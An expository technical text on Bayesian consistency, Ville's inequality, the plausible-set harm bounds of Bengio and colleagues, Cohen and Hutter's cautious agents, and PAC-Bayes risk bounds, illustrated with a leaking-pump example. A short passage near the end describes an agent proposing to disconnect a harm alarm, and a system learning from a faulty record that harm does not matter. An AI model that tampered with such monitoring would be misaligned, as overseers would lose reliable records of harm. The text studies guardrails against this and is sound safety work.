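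Freedman had designed these priors to fail, and many Bayesians answered that nobody would use them. Diaconis and Freedman (1986), in *On the Consistency of Bayes Estimates*, responded with the kind of prior a practising statistician had proposed. In their example, an instrument measures a quantity repeatedly, with errors whose distribution is symmetric around zero but otherwise unknown. The prior combines a normal distribution for the quantity with the widely used Dirichlet prior for the error distribution. For some error distributions with three peaks, the Bayesian estimate keeps swinging between two wrong values, one on each side of the truth, no matter how many measurements are taken, even though the plain average of the measurements converges to the right answer.

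Diaconis and Freedman accept that someone with a sharply defined prior should use it and ignore exceptions that the prior rules out. But when a problem has many unknown parameters, people usually choose the details of the prior for mathematical convenience. Diaconis and Freedman warn that in such problems "the prior can swamp the data, no matter how much data you have".

### Schwartz's conditions

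Freedman later proved that, in a topological sense, most pairs of a truth and a prior are inconsistent. Kleijn (2016) argues in *On the frequentist validity of Bayesian limits* that the only justified conclusion is that Doob's theorem lacks a condition on the prior. Schwartz (1965) had already supplied such a condition in *On Bayes Procedures*. Unlike Doob's theorem, Schwartz's result applies to a specific truth that meets its conditions.

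Schwartz's theorem requires that, for every $\varepsilon > 0$, the prior gives positive weight to the set of theories within KL divergence $\varepsilon$ of the truth. It also requires a statistical test that distinguishes the truth from all theories outside a chosen neighbourhood, with error as small as one likes given enough data. The posterior weight outside the neighbourhood then shrinks exponentially with the number of observations.

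The proof compares the average likelihood of the distant theories with that of the theories within a divergence $\varepsilon$ of the truth, both relative to the likelihood of the truth. Because the test exists, the first average falls at least as fast as $e^{-rn}$ for some positive rate $r$. The second falls no faster than about $e^{-\varepsilon n}$. With $\varepsilon$ chosen smaller than $r$, the posterior weight of the distant theories falls roughly like $e^{-(r-\varepsilon)n}$. The rate $r$ depends on the unknown truth, so an operator still cannot use this result to determine when to trust the posterior.

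For a leak probability strictly between 0 and 1, any prior with a positive density everywhere meets both conditions. The KL condition is not always necessary. In Kleijn's example, the data fall in an interval of known width but unknown position. Two theories that place the interval differently have infinite KL divergence, so no prior meets the condition, but the posterior still concentrates on the right position.

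Schwartz's theorem only brings the posterior close to the truth, and the usual meaning of "close" is fairly loose. Bariletto and Walker (2025), in *On A Necessary Condition For Posterior Inconsistency*, examine an example by Andrew Barron in which the true distribution is uniform between 0 and 1. The competing distributions split this range into tiny intervals and give zero probability to half of them. They still give roughly the right probability to any sizeable interval, so they count as close, and their combined posterior weight comes arbitrarily near to 1 again and again.

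According to Bariletto and Walker, this is the only known failure of its kind when the KL condition holds. They prove that, in a broad class of models, such a failure requires a prior built with precise knowledge of the true distribution, and conclude that it is not a practical concern.

A bound on harm also requires that theories close to the truth predict similar harm. If the probability of a burst in frost jumped from 1% to 60% at a leak probability of exactly 0.1, a posterior concentrated tightly around 0.1 would still leave the operator with both forecasts.

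### A stated confidence for smooth models

The *Bernstein–von Mises theorem* adds a confidence level when a fixed, finite number of parameters describes the theories and the probabilities vary smoothly with them. The true parameter must lie inside the permitted range, not at its edge, and the prior must have a continuous, positive density around it. For large $n$ the posterior is then approximately a normal distribution centred on the value that best fits the data. For a single parameter $\theta$ its variance is

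$$\frac{1}{n\,I(\theta^*)}$$

where the *Fisher information* $I(\theta^*)$ measures how much one observation reveals about the parameter near its true value. The standard deviation therefore shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, and a 95% credible bound is also approximately a 95% confidence bound.

For a leak probability $p$ estimated from $n$ independent restarts, the posterior variance is about $p(1-p)/n$. If 100 of 1,000 ordinary restarts leak, the posterior has a standard deviation of about 0.0095 and the 95% upper bound on $p$ is about 11.6%. With this much data, different smooth priors give nearly the same answer.

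The approximation is poor when harm is rare. For example, if no harm has been observed, the best-fitting value is zero, and a normal distribution centred there is useless. The theorem also doesn't apply to the earlier prior that gave a weight of 0.999 to harm being impossible, because that prior is not smooth and puts nearly all its weight on the edge of the range.

Kleijn notes that the Bernstein–von Mises theorem cannot be expected to hold in general outside models with a fixed, finite number of parameters. Kleijn proves a weaker replacement, in which suitably enlarged credible sets become valid confidence sets as the data grow. This result requires a condition linking the prior to the true distribution. Like the Bernstein–von Mises theorem, it holds only in the limit and gives no guarantee for a given number of observations.

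## What does a posterior guarantee when observations depend on one another?

A system that acts on what it has learned does not produce i.i.d. data, because its observations influence its actions, which influence what it observes next. Bengio and colleagues prove a bound on the probability of harm that does not require i.i.d. data. Unlike their i.i.d. bound, it has a stated confidence and holds from the start rather than after an unknown waiting time $N$.

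In the simulation, an agent repeatedly chooses among ten actions with unknown rewards and favours those that its current posterior rates highly. Each reward changes the posterior, which in turn changes the next choice. The pump operator creates the same kind of dependence: after seeing a leak, the operator restarts the pump only on mild days, so the rest of the record comes from mild days.

Imitation learning, in which a program learns to act like a demonstrator, has the same problem. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, note that earlier formal work avoided the problem by assuming that the environment restarts, so that episodes are i.i.d. even if the steps within them are not. A driving program with only one car does not meet this assumption, because it cannot start again with a new car after a crash.

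### Theories about whole sequences

Without independence, a theory has to give the probability of each observation $z_i$ in light of all the earlier ones. The likelihood of a record of $t$ observations is the product of these probabilities:

$$P_\tau(z_1,\dots,z_t) = \prod_{i=1}^{t} P_\tau(z_i \mid z_1,\dots,z_{i-1})$$

Suppose that under one theory the leak probability starts at 0.1 and doubles after every leak. The sequence leak, dry, leak then has probability $0.1 \times 0.8 \times 0.2 = 0.016$. Bayes' rule works as before, and the operator's choices of when to restart cancel out if they have the same probability under every theory, given the record so far.

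When observations depend on one another, the posterior may not converge to the true theory. For example, two theories can make different predictions about the first observation but the same predictions about all the others, so later data can't distinguish them. The proof for dependent data relies on the weaker fact that the true theory's posterior weight is unlikely ever to fall far below its prior weight.

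### The inverse weight of the true theory

Let $w$ be the current posterior weight of the true theory and $W = 1/w$ its inverse. Let $p^*(z)$ be the probability that the true theory gives to the next observation being $z$, and $m(z)$ the probability that the posterior average gives to it. By Bayes' rule, observing $z$ changes the weight to $w\,p^*(z)/m(z)$, so the new inverse weight is

$$W' = W\,\frac{m(z)}{p^*(z)}$$

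The true theory generates the next observation, so the expected value of $W'$ is an average with the probabilities $p^*(z)$. These cancel:

$$\mathbb{E}[W'] = \sum_{z:\,p^*(z)>0} p^*(z)\,W\,\frac{m(z)}{p^*(z)} = W\sum_{z:\,p^*(z)>0} m(z) \;\le\; W$$

The last sum is at most 1 because the $m(z)$ are probabilities. It is below 1 only if some other theory allows an observation that the true theory rules out. A process that never rises in expectation, like $W$, is a *supermartingale*.

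For example, suppose the pipe is cracked and the three pump theories start with equal weights, so $W = 3$. A leak raises the weight of the cracked-pipe theory to 0.625, which makes $W' = 1.6$. A dry restart lowers the weight to 0.227, which makes $W' = 4.4$. A cracked pipe leaks half the time, so the average of $W'$ is 3, the same as $W$.

In Doob's theorem, the posterior weight is a martingale for an observer who does not know which theory is true. The average of $W'$ instead uses the true theory's probabilities, so the result applies to a dangerous system even if such systems are rare.

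### Ville's inequality

Markov's inequality limits the probability that $W$ is large at one chosen moment. An operator who uses the posterior every day needs a limit that covers all moments together, and adding up the failure probabilities of a thousand separate days would give a useless total. Jean Ville solved this problem in 1939. *Ville's inequality* states that for a nonnegative supermartingale with starting value $W_0 > 0$,

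$$\Pr\left(\sup_{t} W_t \ge \frac{W_0}{\delta}\right) \le \delta$$

where the supremum is, roughly, the highest value that $W$ ever reaches. *On Confidence Sequences for Bounded Random Processes via Universal Gambling Strategies* (2022) describes it as the sequential counterpart of Markov's inequality.

Bengio and colleagues explain the result by treating $W_t$ as the price of a share. The price never rises in expectation, so nobody can expect to profit from holding the share. Suppose a trader buys it for $W_0$ and sells it if the price ever reaches $W_0/\delta$. If this happened with probability above $\delta$, the expected proceeds would exceed $\delta \times W_0/\delta = W_0$, and the trader would expect a profit. So the price can reach $W_0/\delta$ with probability at most $\delta$. The argument requires that the price never go negative, because otherwise losses on an unsold share could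 offset the gains.

The starting price is $1/P(\tau^*)$, the inverse of the true theory's prior weight. Turning the inequality upside down gives Proposition 4.2 of Bengio and colleagues. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$P(\tau^* \mid D_t) \ge \delta\,P(\tau^*) \quad\text{at every time } t$$

where $D_t$ is the data up to time $t$. A bound like this, which holds at all times together with probability at least $1-\delta$, is a *time-uniform bound*. PAC-Bayes theory has time-uniform bounds too.

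With three equally weighted theories and $\delta = 0.05$, the floor for the true theory is one sixtieth, or 1.7%. Seven dry restarts in a row bring the cracked-pipe theory down to 1.1%, but a cracked pipe produces such a run only 0.8% of the time. Other records, such as a longer one with a few leaks, can also bring the theory below the floor. If the pipe is cracked, the probability of ever getting any of these records is at most 5%, however long the operator continues.

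The inequality also limits how well anyone can predict. The true theory loses weight when the posterior average has given the data a higher probability than the true theory did. The floor on that weight means that the average is unlikely ever to give the data more than $1/\delta$ times the probability that the true theory gives. The same limit applies to any forecaster who uses only past data. *Confidence Sequences for Generalized Linear Models via Regret Analysis* (2025) traces this result to Ville, Abraham Wald and Herbert Robbins, and notes that some call it the "no-hypercompression inequality". Good predictions allow a file to be compressed, so no method is likely to compress data much better than one that knows the true distribution.

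### Why the floor cannot be higher

Bengio and colleagues show with an example that no higher floor would hold in general. In a version of the example with a pump, the true theory has a prior weight of 0.01 and gives a 5% probability of a leak at the first restart, while the only rival theory gives 100%. Both theories give a 50% probability of a leak at every later restart.

If the first restart leaks, the weight of the true theory falls to

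$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.01}{0.05 \times 0.01 + 1 \times 0.99} \approx 0.000505$$

The floor for $\delta = 0.05$ is 0.0005. With probability exactly 5%, the weight drops almost to the floor and stays there, because no later restart can separate the theories. With a smaller prior weight, it drops even closer to the floor.

In many other problems the true failure probability is somewhat below $\delta$. The trader's argument introduces no slack when the trader sells at exactly $W_0/\delta$, but a price that moves in jumps usually overshoots that level. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) notes that the inequality can be exact for continuous processes and describes it as "quite tight" in practice, where time is discrete.

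### From weight to harm

The simplest bound on harm multiplies each theory's posterior weight by its predicted harm, as the i.i.d. rule did. Let $M$ be the largest of these products. The true theory's own product cannot exceed $M$, so its harm probability is at most $M$ divided by its weight. That weight is probably at least $\delta P(\tau^*)$, which gives Proposition 4.3:

$$P(H=1 \mid x, \tau^*) \le \frac{M}{\delta\,P(\tau^*)}$$

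The bound holds with probability at least $1-\delta$, but it is often vacuous. If the true theory has a prior weight of 0.001 and $\delta = 0.05$, the divisor is 0.00005, so even when the posterior has settled on the true theory, the bound is 20,000 times the true probability of harm.

Bengio and colleagues get a much stronger bound by excluding implausible theories and using the undiluted forecasts of the rest. They rank the theories from highest to lowest posterior weight. The *plausible set* contains every theory whose weight is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined weight of that theory and all those ranked above it. After four dry restarts, the pump theories have weights of 0.582, 0.363 and 0.055. The worn pipe, ranked second, has $0.363/0.945 = 38\%$ of the combined weight of the top two theories, and the cracked pipe, ranked third, has 5.5% of the combined weight of all three.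 With $\alpha = 0.10$, the set would therefore leave out the cracked pipe.

A fixed cut-off on the weight would be simpler, but it could exclude every theory. If a thousand theories each have a weight of 0.001, none passes a cut-off of 0.01, but the plausible set with $\alpha = 0.01$ contains the first hundred. The plausible set always contains the top-ranked theory, and it is finite even if the list of theories is infinite.

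Proposition 4.4 states that if $\alpha < \delta P(\tau^*)$, the true theory is in the plausible set at all times with probability at least $1-\delta$. The combined weight of any group of theories is at most 1, so a theory with a weight of at least $\alpha$ always qualifies. The floor keeps the true theory's weight above $\alpha$. Proposition 4.5 follows at once, for the same reason that the highest forecast on the committee is a safe bound:

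$$P(H=1 \mid x, \tau^*) \le \max_{\tau \text{ in the plausible set}} P(H=1 \mid x, \tau)$$

A cautious theory again has the highest forecast. The table compares the methods for a restart in frost, with $\delta = 0.05$ and $\alpha$ just below one sixtieth.

| Method | After 4 dry restarts | After 8 dry restarts |
|---|---|---|
| Posterior average | 4.6% | 1.7% |
| Rule for i.i.d. data | 60% | 1% |
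| Proposition 4.3 | Vacuous | 43% |
| Plausible set | 60% | 2% |

After eight dry restarts, the plausible set no longer includes the cracked pipe. The 2% bound is then correct if the pipe is sound or worn. If the pipe is cracked, 2% is far too low, but such records fall within the 5% of failures that the guarantee allows.

Like the i.i.d. bound, this one covers every context and every definition of harm at once. Someone who wants bounds on fifty kinds of harm does not have to divide $\delta$ among them, as the zero-failure test requires, and can choose an action after comparing all the bounds. But a low bound on each action does not make a long series of actions safe. Bengio and colleagues point out that if each of 25 actions has a 10% probability of harm, at least one causes harm about 93% of the time.

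### The dangerous theory with a weight of 0.001

In the earlier example, a system caused harm in 1% of uses, but the 95% credible bound was zero because the theory that harm is impossible had nearly all the weight. The plausible set fixes this problem if it covers the dangerous theory. That theory had a prior weight of 0.001, so for $\delta = 0.05$, covering it requires $\alpha$ below $0.05 \times 0.001 = 0.00005$.

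With $\alpha$ just below 0.00005, the dangerous theory's weight after 100 clean trials, 0.00037, is still more than seven times the cut-off, so the bound is correctly 1%. After 299 clean trials the theory leaves the set, and the bound falls to zero. A dangerous system gets through 299 trials without harm with probability $0.99^{299}$, or 4.95%. If it causes harm before then, the harmless theory is refuted and the bound stays at 1%. The bound is therefore false at some point for 4.95% of dangerous systems, whereas the credible bound was false for 36.6% of them after 100 trials.

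The zero-failure test also needs 299 clean trials to show with 95% confidence that the probability of harm is below 1%. The two methods agree because the cut-off is proportional to the dangerous theory's prior weight, so the prior almost cancels out. A prior weight of 0.0001 would not reduce the number of clean trials needed if the assessor also made $\alpha$ ten times smaller.

### Choosing the cut-off without knowing the truth

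The assessor doesn't know which theory is true, so doesn't know its prior weight $P(\tau^*)$. If the list of theories is short, the assessor can safely use the smallest prior weight on the list instead. An infinite list has no smallest weight, so choosing $\alpha$ means assuming that the true theory had a prior weight above $\alpha/\delta$. Cohen and colleagues, who introduced the plausible set, recommend an $\alpha$ a few orders of magnitude below the prior weight of the truth, but give no general advice on estimating that weight.

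Another method compares each theory's posterior weight with its prior weight. *Confidence sequences for sampling without replacement* (2020) uses the ratio of prior to posterior weight, which for the true theory starts at 1 and never rises in expectation. An assessor can therefore keep every theory whose posterior weight is at least $\delta$ times its prior weight. This set contains the true theory at all times with probability at least $1-\delta$, and the assessor doesn't have to guess $P(\tau^*)$. But it also keeps a theory that predicts disaster and has a prior weight of one in a trillion, until the data reduce its posterior weight to less than $\delta$ times that prior. When there are many theories, this can easily make the bound on harm vacuous, whereas the plausible set drops such theories because their weight is so small.

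The ratio also works when the theories form a continuum and each has zero weight, because we can divide the posterior density by the prior density. With a uniform prior on the probability of harm $p$, this ratio is $(n+1)(1-p)^n$ after $n$ clean trials. Keeping the values of $p$ for which it is at least 0.05 gives a bound of 0.99% after 1,000 clean trials. The zero-failure bound is 0.30%, so requiring the bound to hold at all times makes it about three times as high.

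In return, the assessor can check the data after every trial and stop whenever the result looks good. The assessor can't do this with the Clopper–Pearson method, which allows for trials that end in harm. Its 95% bound is reliable for a number of trials fixed in advance, but if the assessor recalculates it after every trial, it will almost certainly be false at some point in a long enough series.

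Another forecaster can replace the posterior average. *Confidence Estimation via Sequential Likelihood Mixing* (2025) describes a method, going back to Robbins, that predicts each observation using an estimate from the earlier ones. A parameter value stays in the confidence set as long as the forecaster's likelihood is at most $1/\delta$ times the likelihood under that value. Better forecasts rule out wrong values sooner, which makes the set smaller.

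### Agents with a mentor

The proof by Bengio and colleagues builds on earlier work about agents that avoid disasters nobody has described to them. In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) define an agent that collects world-models, starting with the most probable, until their combined posterior probability reaches $\beta$. The agent scores each plan by its lowest expected reward under any of these models and chooses the plan with the highest score.

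Such an agent tends to avoid anything new, even when it would be useful. In the earlier example of the pipe that may be brittle in frost, ordinary restarts never change the brittle theory's 1% weight, so the plausible set for $\delta = 0.05$ always includes that theory and the bound for a restart in frost stays at 60%. This is the right answer if the pipe is brittle, but if the pipe is sound, the operator will never find out. Cohen and Hutter let the agent hand some decisions to a mentor, who may try things that the agent would not. The probability that the agent asks for help depends on how much better it estimates the mentor might do, and it always asks when every plan has a worst case of zero reward.

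Cohen and Hutter's main safety result concerns any event $E$ that has not yet happened, such as a particular catastrophe. For every such event within a chosen limit of computational complexity, they assume that the agent's list of models includes a twin of the true world-model. The twin is identical to the true model until $E$ happens, and then gives zero reward forever. Before $E$ happens, the two models fit the data equally well, so the ratio $c_E$ of their weights does not change. Ville's inequality (Cohen and Hutter use a version named after Doob) keeps the true model's weight above a floor, so the twin's weight also stays above a floor.

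If $\beta$ is close enough to 1, the twin is among the models that the agent considers. The worst case for causing $E$ is then zero reward, so the agent does something else or asks the mentor. The probability that it ever causes $E$ for the first time is at most

$$\frac{1-\beta}{c_E\,P(\tau^*)}$$

With $P(\tau^*) = 0.01$ and $c_E = 0.1$, a limit of 5% requires $\beta = 0.99995$. The designers don't need to describe or recognise $E$. The mentor may still cause $E$, so the result prevents a catastrophe only if the mentor would never cause one.

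Cohen and Hutter also prove, though only in the limit, that the agent does at least as well as the mentor and that its probability of asking for help tends to zero. The agent's behavior can still differ from the mentor's. If the mentor chooses heads or tails by tossing a fair coin, and heads earns twice as much, the agent will choose heads more than half the time.

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda use the same method for an agent meant to imitate a demonstrator. Each of its theories describes how the demonstrator chooses actions. The agent takes each action with the lowest probability that any theory in the plausible set gives it, and asks the demonstrator for help with the remaining probability. For example, if the set contains two theories, and one gives two actions probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 while the other gives 0.5 to each, the agent takes the first action with probability 0.5, takes the second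 with probability 0.3, and asks for help with probability 0.2.

The true theory provably stays in the plausible set with probability at least $1 - \alpha/P(\tau^*)$, and Proposition 4.4 is a variant of this result. While the true theory is in the set, the agent is never more likely to choose an action on its own than the demonstrator would be. An event that would be extremely rare with the demonstrator in charge also remains unlikely with the agent in charge, though the bound on its probability is much weaker.

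An agent could satisfy these guarantees by always asking, so Cohen and colleagues also limit its requests. They prove that the cubes of its asking probabilities, added up over its whole life, have an expected total of at most

$$|\mathcal{A}|\,\alpha^{-3}\left(\frac{24}{P(\tau^*)} + 12\right)$$

where $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of actions. The total is finite, so requests must become rare eventually, but it can be enormous. With two actions, a prior weight of 0.01 and $\alpha = 0.0005$, the limit is about 39 trillion.

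The agent needed far less help than the proven limit allows in a simulated travel agency, where it learned to choose restaurants for three fussy clients. It started with about half a million theories of how the human expert chose, and used $\alpha = 10^{-14}$. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked the expert an average of 487 times, and no client left. The proven limit can therefore be very loose, although the true theory was among those the agent started with and the task was small enough for exact calculation.

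Cohen and colleagues suggest letting the demonstrator act alone at first and using the resulting posterior as the new prior. If half the theories by weight make a confident wrong prediction at each step, the true theory's weight roughly doubles each time, and ten steps would raise it from 0.001 to about one half. The method helps much less if each false theory differs from the truth at only one step, because the data then eliminate the theories one by one.

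### The limit on total prediction error

An older guarantee for dependent data, due to Ray Solomonoff, concerns the posterior average. Hutter, in *Convergence and Loss Bounds for Bayesian Sequence Prediction*, derives it from the fact that the average includes the true theory. The average therefore gives any record at least $P(\tau^*)$ times the probability that the true theory gives it. Let $p^*_t$ and $m_t$ be the forecasts of observation $t$ by the true theory and the posterior average. Taking logarithms turns the product of the forecasts into a sum, and so

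$$\sum_{t} \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(p^*_t \,\|\, m_t)\big] \le \log\frac{1}{P(\tau^*)}$$

The total squared error has the same limit, which is 6.9 for a prior weight of 0.001, however long the record becomes. With that prior weight, the expected number of forecasts wrong by more than 0.1 is at most 690. The limit depends only on the logarithm of the prior weight, so it stays small even if the true theory started with very little weight.

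But we can't tell from the guarantee when the errors will occur. In the two-theory example, the posterior average probability of harm for a dangerous system starts at 0.00001, a thousandth of the true value. It stays at or below 0.00001 until the first harm, which comes after 100 uses on average, and is exactly right afterwards. So the posterior average is wrong only before the first harm, when a guardrail would be most useful.

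The guarantee also covers only errors in predicting observations that were actually made. If the operator never restarts the pump in frost, the posterior average can predict every ordinary restart perfectly and still be completely wrong about restarts in frost. Hutter's related bounds on the losses from decisions assume that actions don't influence the environment. According to Cohen and Hutter, the only known finite performance bounds for agents in general environments concern predictions about the consequences of the agent's own policy. They note that no algorithm can guarantee performance close to that of the best policy in every environment, because some environments contain traps from which the agent cannot recover.

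Lattimore, Hutter and Sunehag (2013), in *Concentration and Confidence for Discrete Bayesian Sequence Predictors*, came closer to a bound for a single moment. They point out that nobody can calculate the error of the posterior average without knowing the true theory. They therefore keep only theories whose posterior weight has never fallen below $\delta P(\tau^*)$, and use the largest suitably weighted error under any of them. This gives an upper limit on the current error that holds at all times with probability at least $1-\delta$. Because $P(\tau^*)$ is unknown, they fix its value by giving equal prior weights to a finite list of theories. Their limit applies to the next observation, whereas Bengio and colleagues bound harm in any context, including one that has never occurred.

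### When the record of harm is wrong

A system learns about harm from records, which may be wrong. Suppose an alarm is meant to sound when a pipe bursts, and two theories differ only in whether harm means the pipe bursting or the alarm sounding. As long as the alarm works, both theories give every record the same probability, so more data doesn't change the ratio of their posterior weights and can't show the system that people care about the pipe rather than the alarm.

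Bengio and colleagues point out that a failed alarm makes the situation worse. A burst without an alarm goes into the record as harmless, which counts as evidence against the theory that harm means a burst. The system would then learn that bursts don't matter, because it accurately observed a faulty record.

Now suppose an agent proposes to disconnect the alarm and restart the pump, and that this would cause a burst with a probability of 60%. The burst theory predicts this probability, while the alarm theory predicts no harm. If their weights are 0.1 and 0.9, the posterior average is 6%, and a guardrail that compares this average with a threshold of 10% would allow the action. If $\alpha$ is small enough, the plausible set contains both theories, so a guardrail that uses the highest forecast in the set, 60%, would reject the action.

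The floor protects the burst theory for the same reason it protects the twin in Cohen and Hutter's proof. The alarm theory describes how the record really arises, so its weight probably stays above the floor, and the burst theory's weight remains a fixed fraction of the alarm theory's weight until the alarm first fails. If the burst theory also counts disconnecting the alarm as harm, a guardrail based on the plausible set can block the first attempt to tamper with the alarm. But after the first failure, the burst theory may lose so much weight that it leaves the set.

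## How does PAC-Bayes bound risk without assuming a true theory?

The Bayesian bounds can fail if the true theory is missing from the list. PAC-Bayes theory doesn't need such a list, because it bounds how often prediction rules are wrong, whatever process generates the data.

Suppose a company records the sound of 10,000 pumps just before a restart and notes which ones then leak. A *predictor* $f$ is any rule that turns a recording into a forecast of "leak" or "no leak". Its loss is 1 for a wrong forecast and 0 for a right one. The empirical risk $r(f)$ is the fraction of wrong forecasts among the 10,000, and the true risk $R(f)$ is the probability of a wrong forecast for a new pump from the same population. If the data are i.i.d., the bounds below hold for any loss between 0 and 1, even if none of the company's predictors describes how leaks come about and all of them forecast poorly.

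### One predictor chosen in advance

If the company picks a predictor before looking at the data, *Hoeffding's inequality* limits how far the empirical risk is likely to fall below the true risk. In its exponential form, for every $\lambda > 0$,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[e^{\lambda(R(f)-r(f))}\right] \le e^{\lambda^2/(8n)}$$

where the average is over the datasets that might have come up. The exponential is large when the data flatter the predictor. By Markov's inequality, it exceeds $e^{\lambda^2/(8n)}/\delta$ with probability at most $\delta$. Taking logarithms and choosing the best $\lambda$ gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

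$$R(f) \le r(f) + \sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

With 10,000 recordings and $\delta = 0.05$, the added term is 0.012. A predictor that is wrong on 2% of the recordings therefore has a true risk of at most 3.2%, with 95% confidence.

### Choosing a predictor after seeing the data

This bound can fail if the company tries many predictors and keeps the best. Suppose 1,024 predictors guess by tossing fair coins, and the company tests them on ten recordings. On average, one of them gets all ten right. Hoeffding's bound on that predictor's risk is 39%, but the true risk is 50%.

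The *union bound* fixes this. The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, so if each of $M$ predictors gets a failure probability of $\delta/M$, all the bounds hold together with probability at least $1-\delta$:

$$R(f) \le r(f) + \sqrt{\frac{\log(M/\delta)}{2n}} \quad\text{for all } M \text{ predictors}$$

For the lucky coin-tosser, this gives a bound of 70%, which holds. In an example from Alquier, the best of 100 classifiers is wrong on 26% of 1,000 cases, and the 95% bound on its true risk is 32.2%. If that classifier had been the only candidate, the bound would have been 29.9%.

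The bound depends on the number of predictors only through its logarithm, so the company can consider many of them. With 10,000 recordings, a million candidates raise the added term from 0.012 to 0.029. But modern predictors come from far larger families. Alquier describes a small neural network with about a million weights, each either +1 or −1. It has $2^{1{,}000{,}100}$ possible settings, and with 10,000 training images the union bound is far above 1 even if the network makes no errors on them.

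### Replacing the count with a divergence

The company can also divide $\delta$ unequally. *PAC-Bayes Mini-tutorial* (Van Erven, 2014) gives each predictor a weight $\pi(f)$, with weights that sum to one, and a failure probability of $\pi(f)\,\delta$. This replaces the term $\log M$ with $\log(1/\pi(f))$. The new term is 0.69 for a predictor with a weight of one half and 13.8 for one with a weight of one in a million. These weights are called the *prior*. The company must fix them before seeing the data, but they don't have to represent anyone's beliefs.

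The union bound gives no guarantee when the predictors form a continuum, because each has zero weight and the term is infinite. It is also looser than necessary when many predictors are nearly identical, because it counts each one's possible failure separately.

PAC-Bayes solves both problems by bounding the average risk of a group of predictors. After seeing the data, the company can choose any distribution $\rho$ over predictors, called the *PAC-Bayes posterior*. The true and empirical risks averaged over $\rho$ are $R(\rho)$ and $r(\rho)$. The divergence $\mathrm{KL}(\rho\,\|\,\pi)$ then replaces the logarithm.

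If $\rho$ puts all its weight on one predictor, the divergence is $\log(1/\pi(f))$, as in the weighted union bound. Spreading the weight makes the divergence smaller. Suppose a million predictors have equal prior weight and 1,000 of them do equally well. Putting all the weight on one of them gives a divergence of 13.8, while dividing it equally among all 1,000 gives 6.9.

When parameters are continuous, the divergence depends on how precisely $\rho$ fixes each one. Suppose a parameter has a normal prior with standard deviation 1. A normal posterior with the same centre has a divergence of 1.8 nats if its standard deviation is 0.1, and 6.4 nats if it is 0.001. Fixing the parameter exactly would make the divergence infinite, so the company must choose a $\rho$ with some spread.

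### The theorem and its proof

The following bound is essentially due to Olivier Catoni, and Alquier uses it to introduce the subject. Fix a prior $\pi$, a number $\lambda > 0$ and a failure probability $\delta$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, for every distribution $\rho$ at once,

$$R(\rho) \le r(\rho) + \frac{\lambda}{8n} + \frac{\mathrm{KL}(\rho\,\|\,\pi) + \log(1/\delta)}{\lambda}$$

The proof has four steps. It uses sums over predictors, which become integrals for a continuum.

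1. *Exponential moment.* By Hoeffding's inequality, the quantity $e^{\lambda(R(f)-r(f))-\lambda^2/(8n)}$ has an average of at most 1 over datasets, for each predictor $f$.

2. *Averaging over the prior.* Let $U$ be the average of these quantities over predictors, with the prior weights:
$$U = \sum_f \pi(f)\,e^{\lambda(R(f)-r(f))-\lambda^2/(8n)}$$
The prior doesn't depend on the data, so the order of averaging makes no difference, and $\mathbb{E}[U] \le 1$.

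3. *Change of measure.* For any function $g$ and any $\rho$,
$$\log \sum_f \pi(f)\,e^{g(f)} \;\ge\; \sum_f \rho(f)\,g(f) - \mathrm{KL}(\rho\,\|\,\pi)$$
To see this, keep only the predictors to which $\rho$ gives weight, which cannot increase the left side, and write $\pi(f)\,e^{g(f)}$ as $\rho(f)\,e^{g(f)-\log(\rho(f)/\pi(f))}$. The logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms, which gives the right side. With $g(f) = \lambda(R(f)-r(f))-\lambda^2/(8n)$, the result is
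$$\log U \ge \lambda\big(R(\rho)-r(\rho)\big) - \frac{\lambda^2}{8n} - \mathrm{KL}(\rho\,\|\,\pi)$$

4. *Markov's inequality.* Since $U$ is nonnegative and has an average of at most 1, it is below $1/\delta$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. Then $\log U < \log(1/\delta)$, and rearranging the last line gives the theorem.

The quantity $U$ doesn't involve $\rho$, so if its value on the data is below $1/\delta$, the bound holds for every $\rho$, including one the company picked because it gave a low bound.

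No step requires any predictor to be right. If all the predictors are poor, their empirical risk will usually be high, and so will the bound. The proof uses the i.i.d. data and bounded loss only in step 1, and the fixed prior only in step 2. Rivasplata, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2020), in *PAC-Bayes Analysis Beyond the Usual Bounds*, point out that these three requirements serve only to bound the average of $U$, so a proof that bounds it another way can drop them.

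In PAC-Bayes, a prior that favours the wrong predictors increases the divergence and so loosens the bound, but the bound still holds with the stated confidence. By contrast, in the earlier example, a prior weight of 0.999 on the theory that harm is impossible made the credible bound false for 36.6% of dangerous systems.

The best value of $\lambda$ depends on the divergence, which the company learns only after seeing the data, so it can try several values and apply a union bound to them. Alquier shows that a grid of values, each $e$ times the last, adds only about $\log\log n$ to the divergence.

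### What each version improved

John Shawe-Taylor and Robert Williamson published a PAC analysis of a Bayesian estimator in 1997. David McAllester proved the first PAC-Bayes bounds soon afterwards, initially for finite or countable sets of predictors and in 1999 for any set. His bound has a square-root form without a $\lambda$ to choose. With a constant that Andreas Maurer later improved, it is

$$R(\rho) \le r(\rho) + \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\rho\,\|\,\pi) + \log(2\sqrt{n}/\delta)}{2n}}$$

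Suppose the company's PAC-Bayes posterior has an empirical risk of 0.02 and a divergence of 100 nats from the prior. With $n = 10{,}000$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the square-root term is 0.074, so the bound on the true risk is 0.094.

John Langford and Matthias Seeger found a tighter form in 2001. They measured the gap between the two risks with the *binary KL divergence*, which is the KL divergence between two biased coins:

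$$\mathrm{kl}(q\,\|\,p) = q\log\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\log\frac{1-q}{1-p}$$

In the version of Maurer (2004), in *A Note on the PAC Bayesian Theorem*, with probability at least $1-\delta$ and for every $\rho$,

$$\mathrm{kl}\big(r(\rho)\,\|\,R(\rho)\big) \le B, \qquad B = \frac{\mathrm{KL}(\rho\,\|\,\pi) + \log(2\sqrt{n}/\delta)}{n}$$

The bound on the risk is the largest $p$ for which $\mathrm{kl}(r(\rho)\,\|\,p) \le B$. A computer finds it by trying values of $p$. In the example, $B = 0.0108$ and the bound is 0.048, about half the square-root bound.

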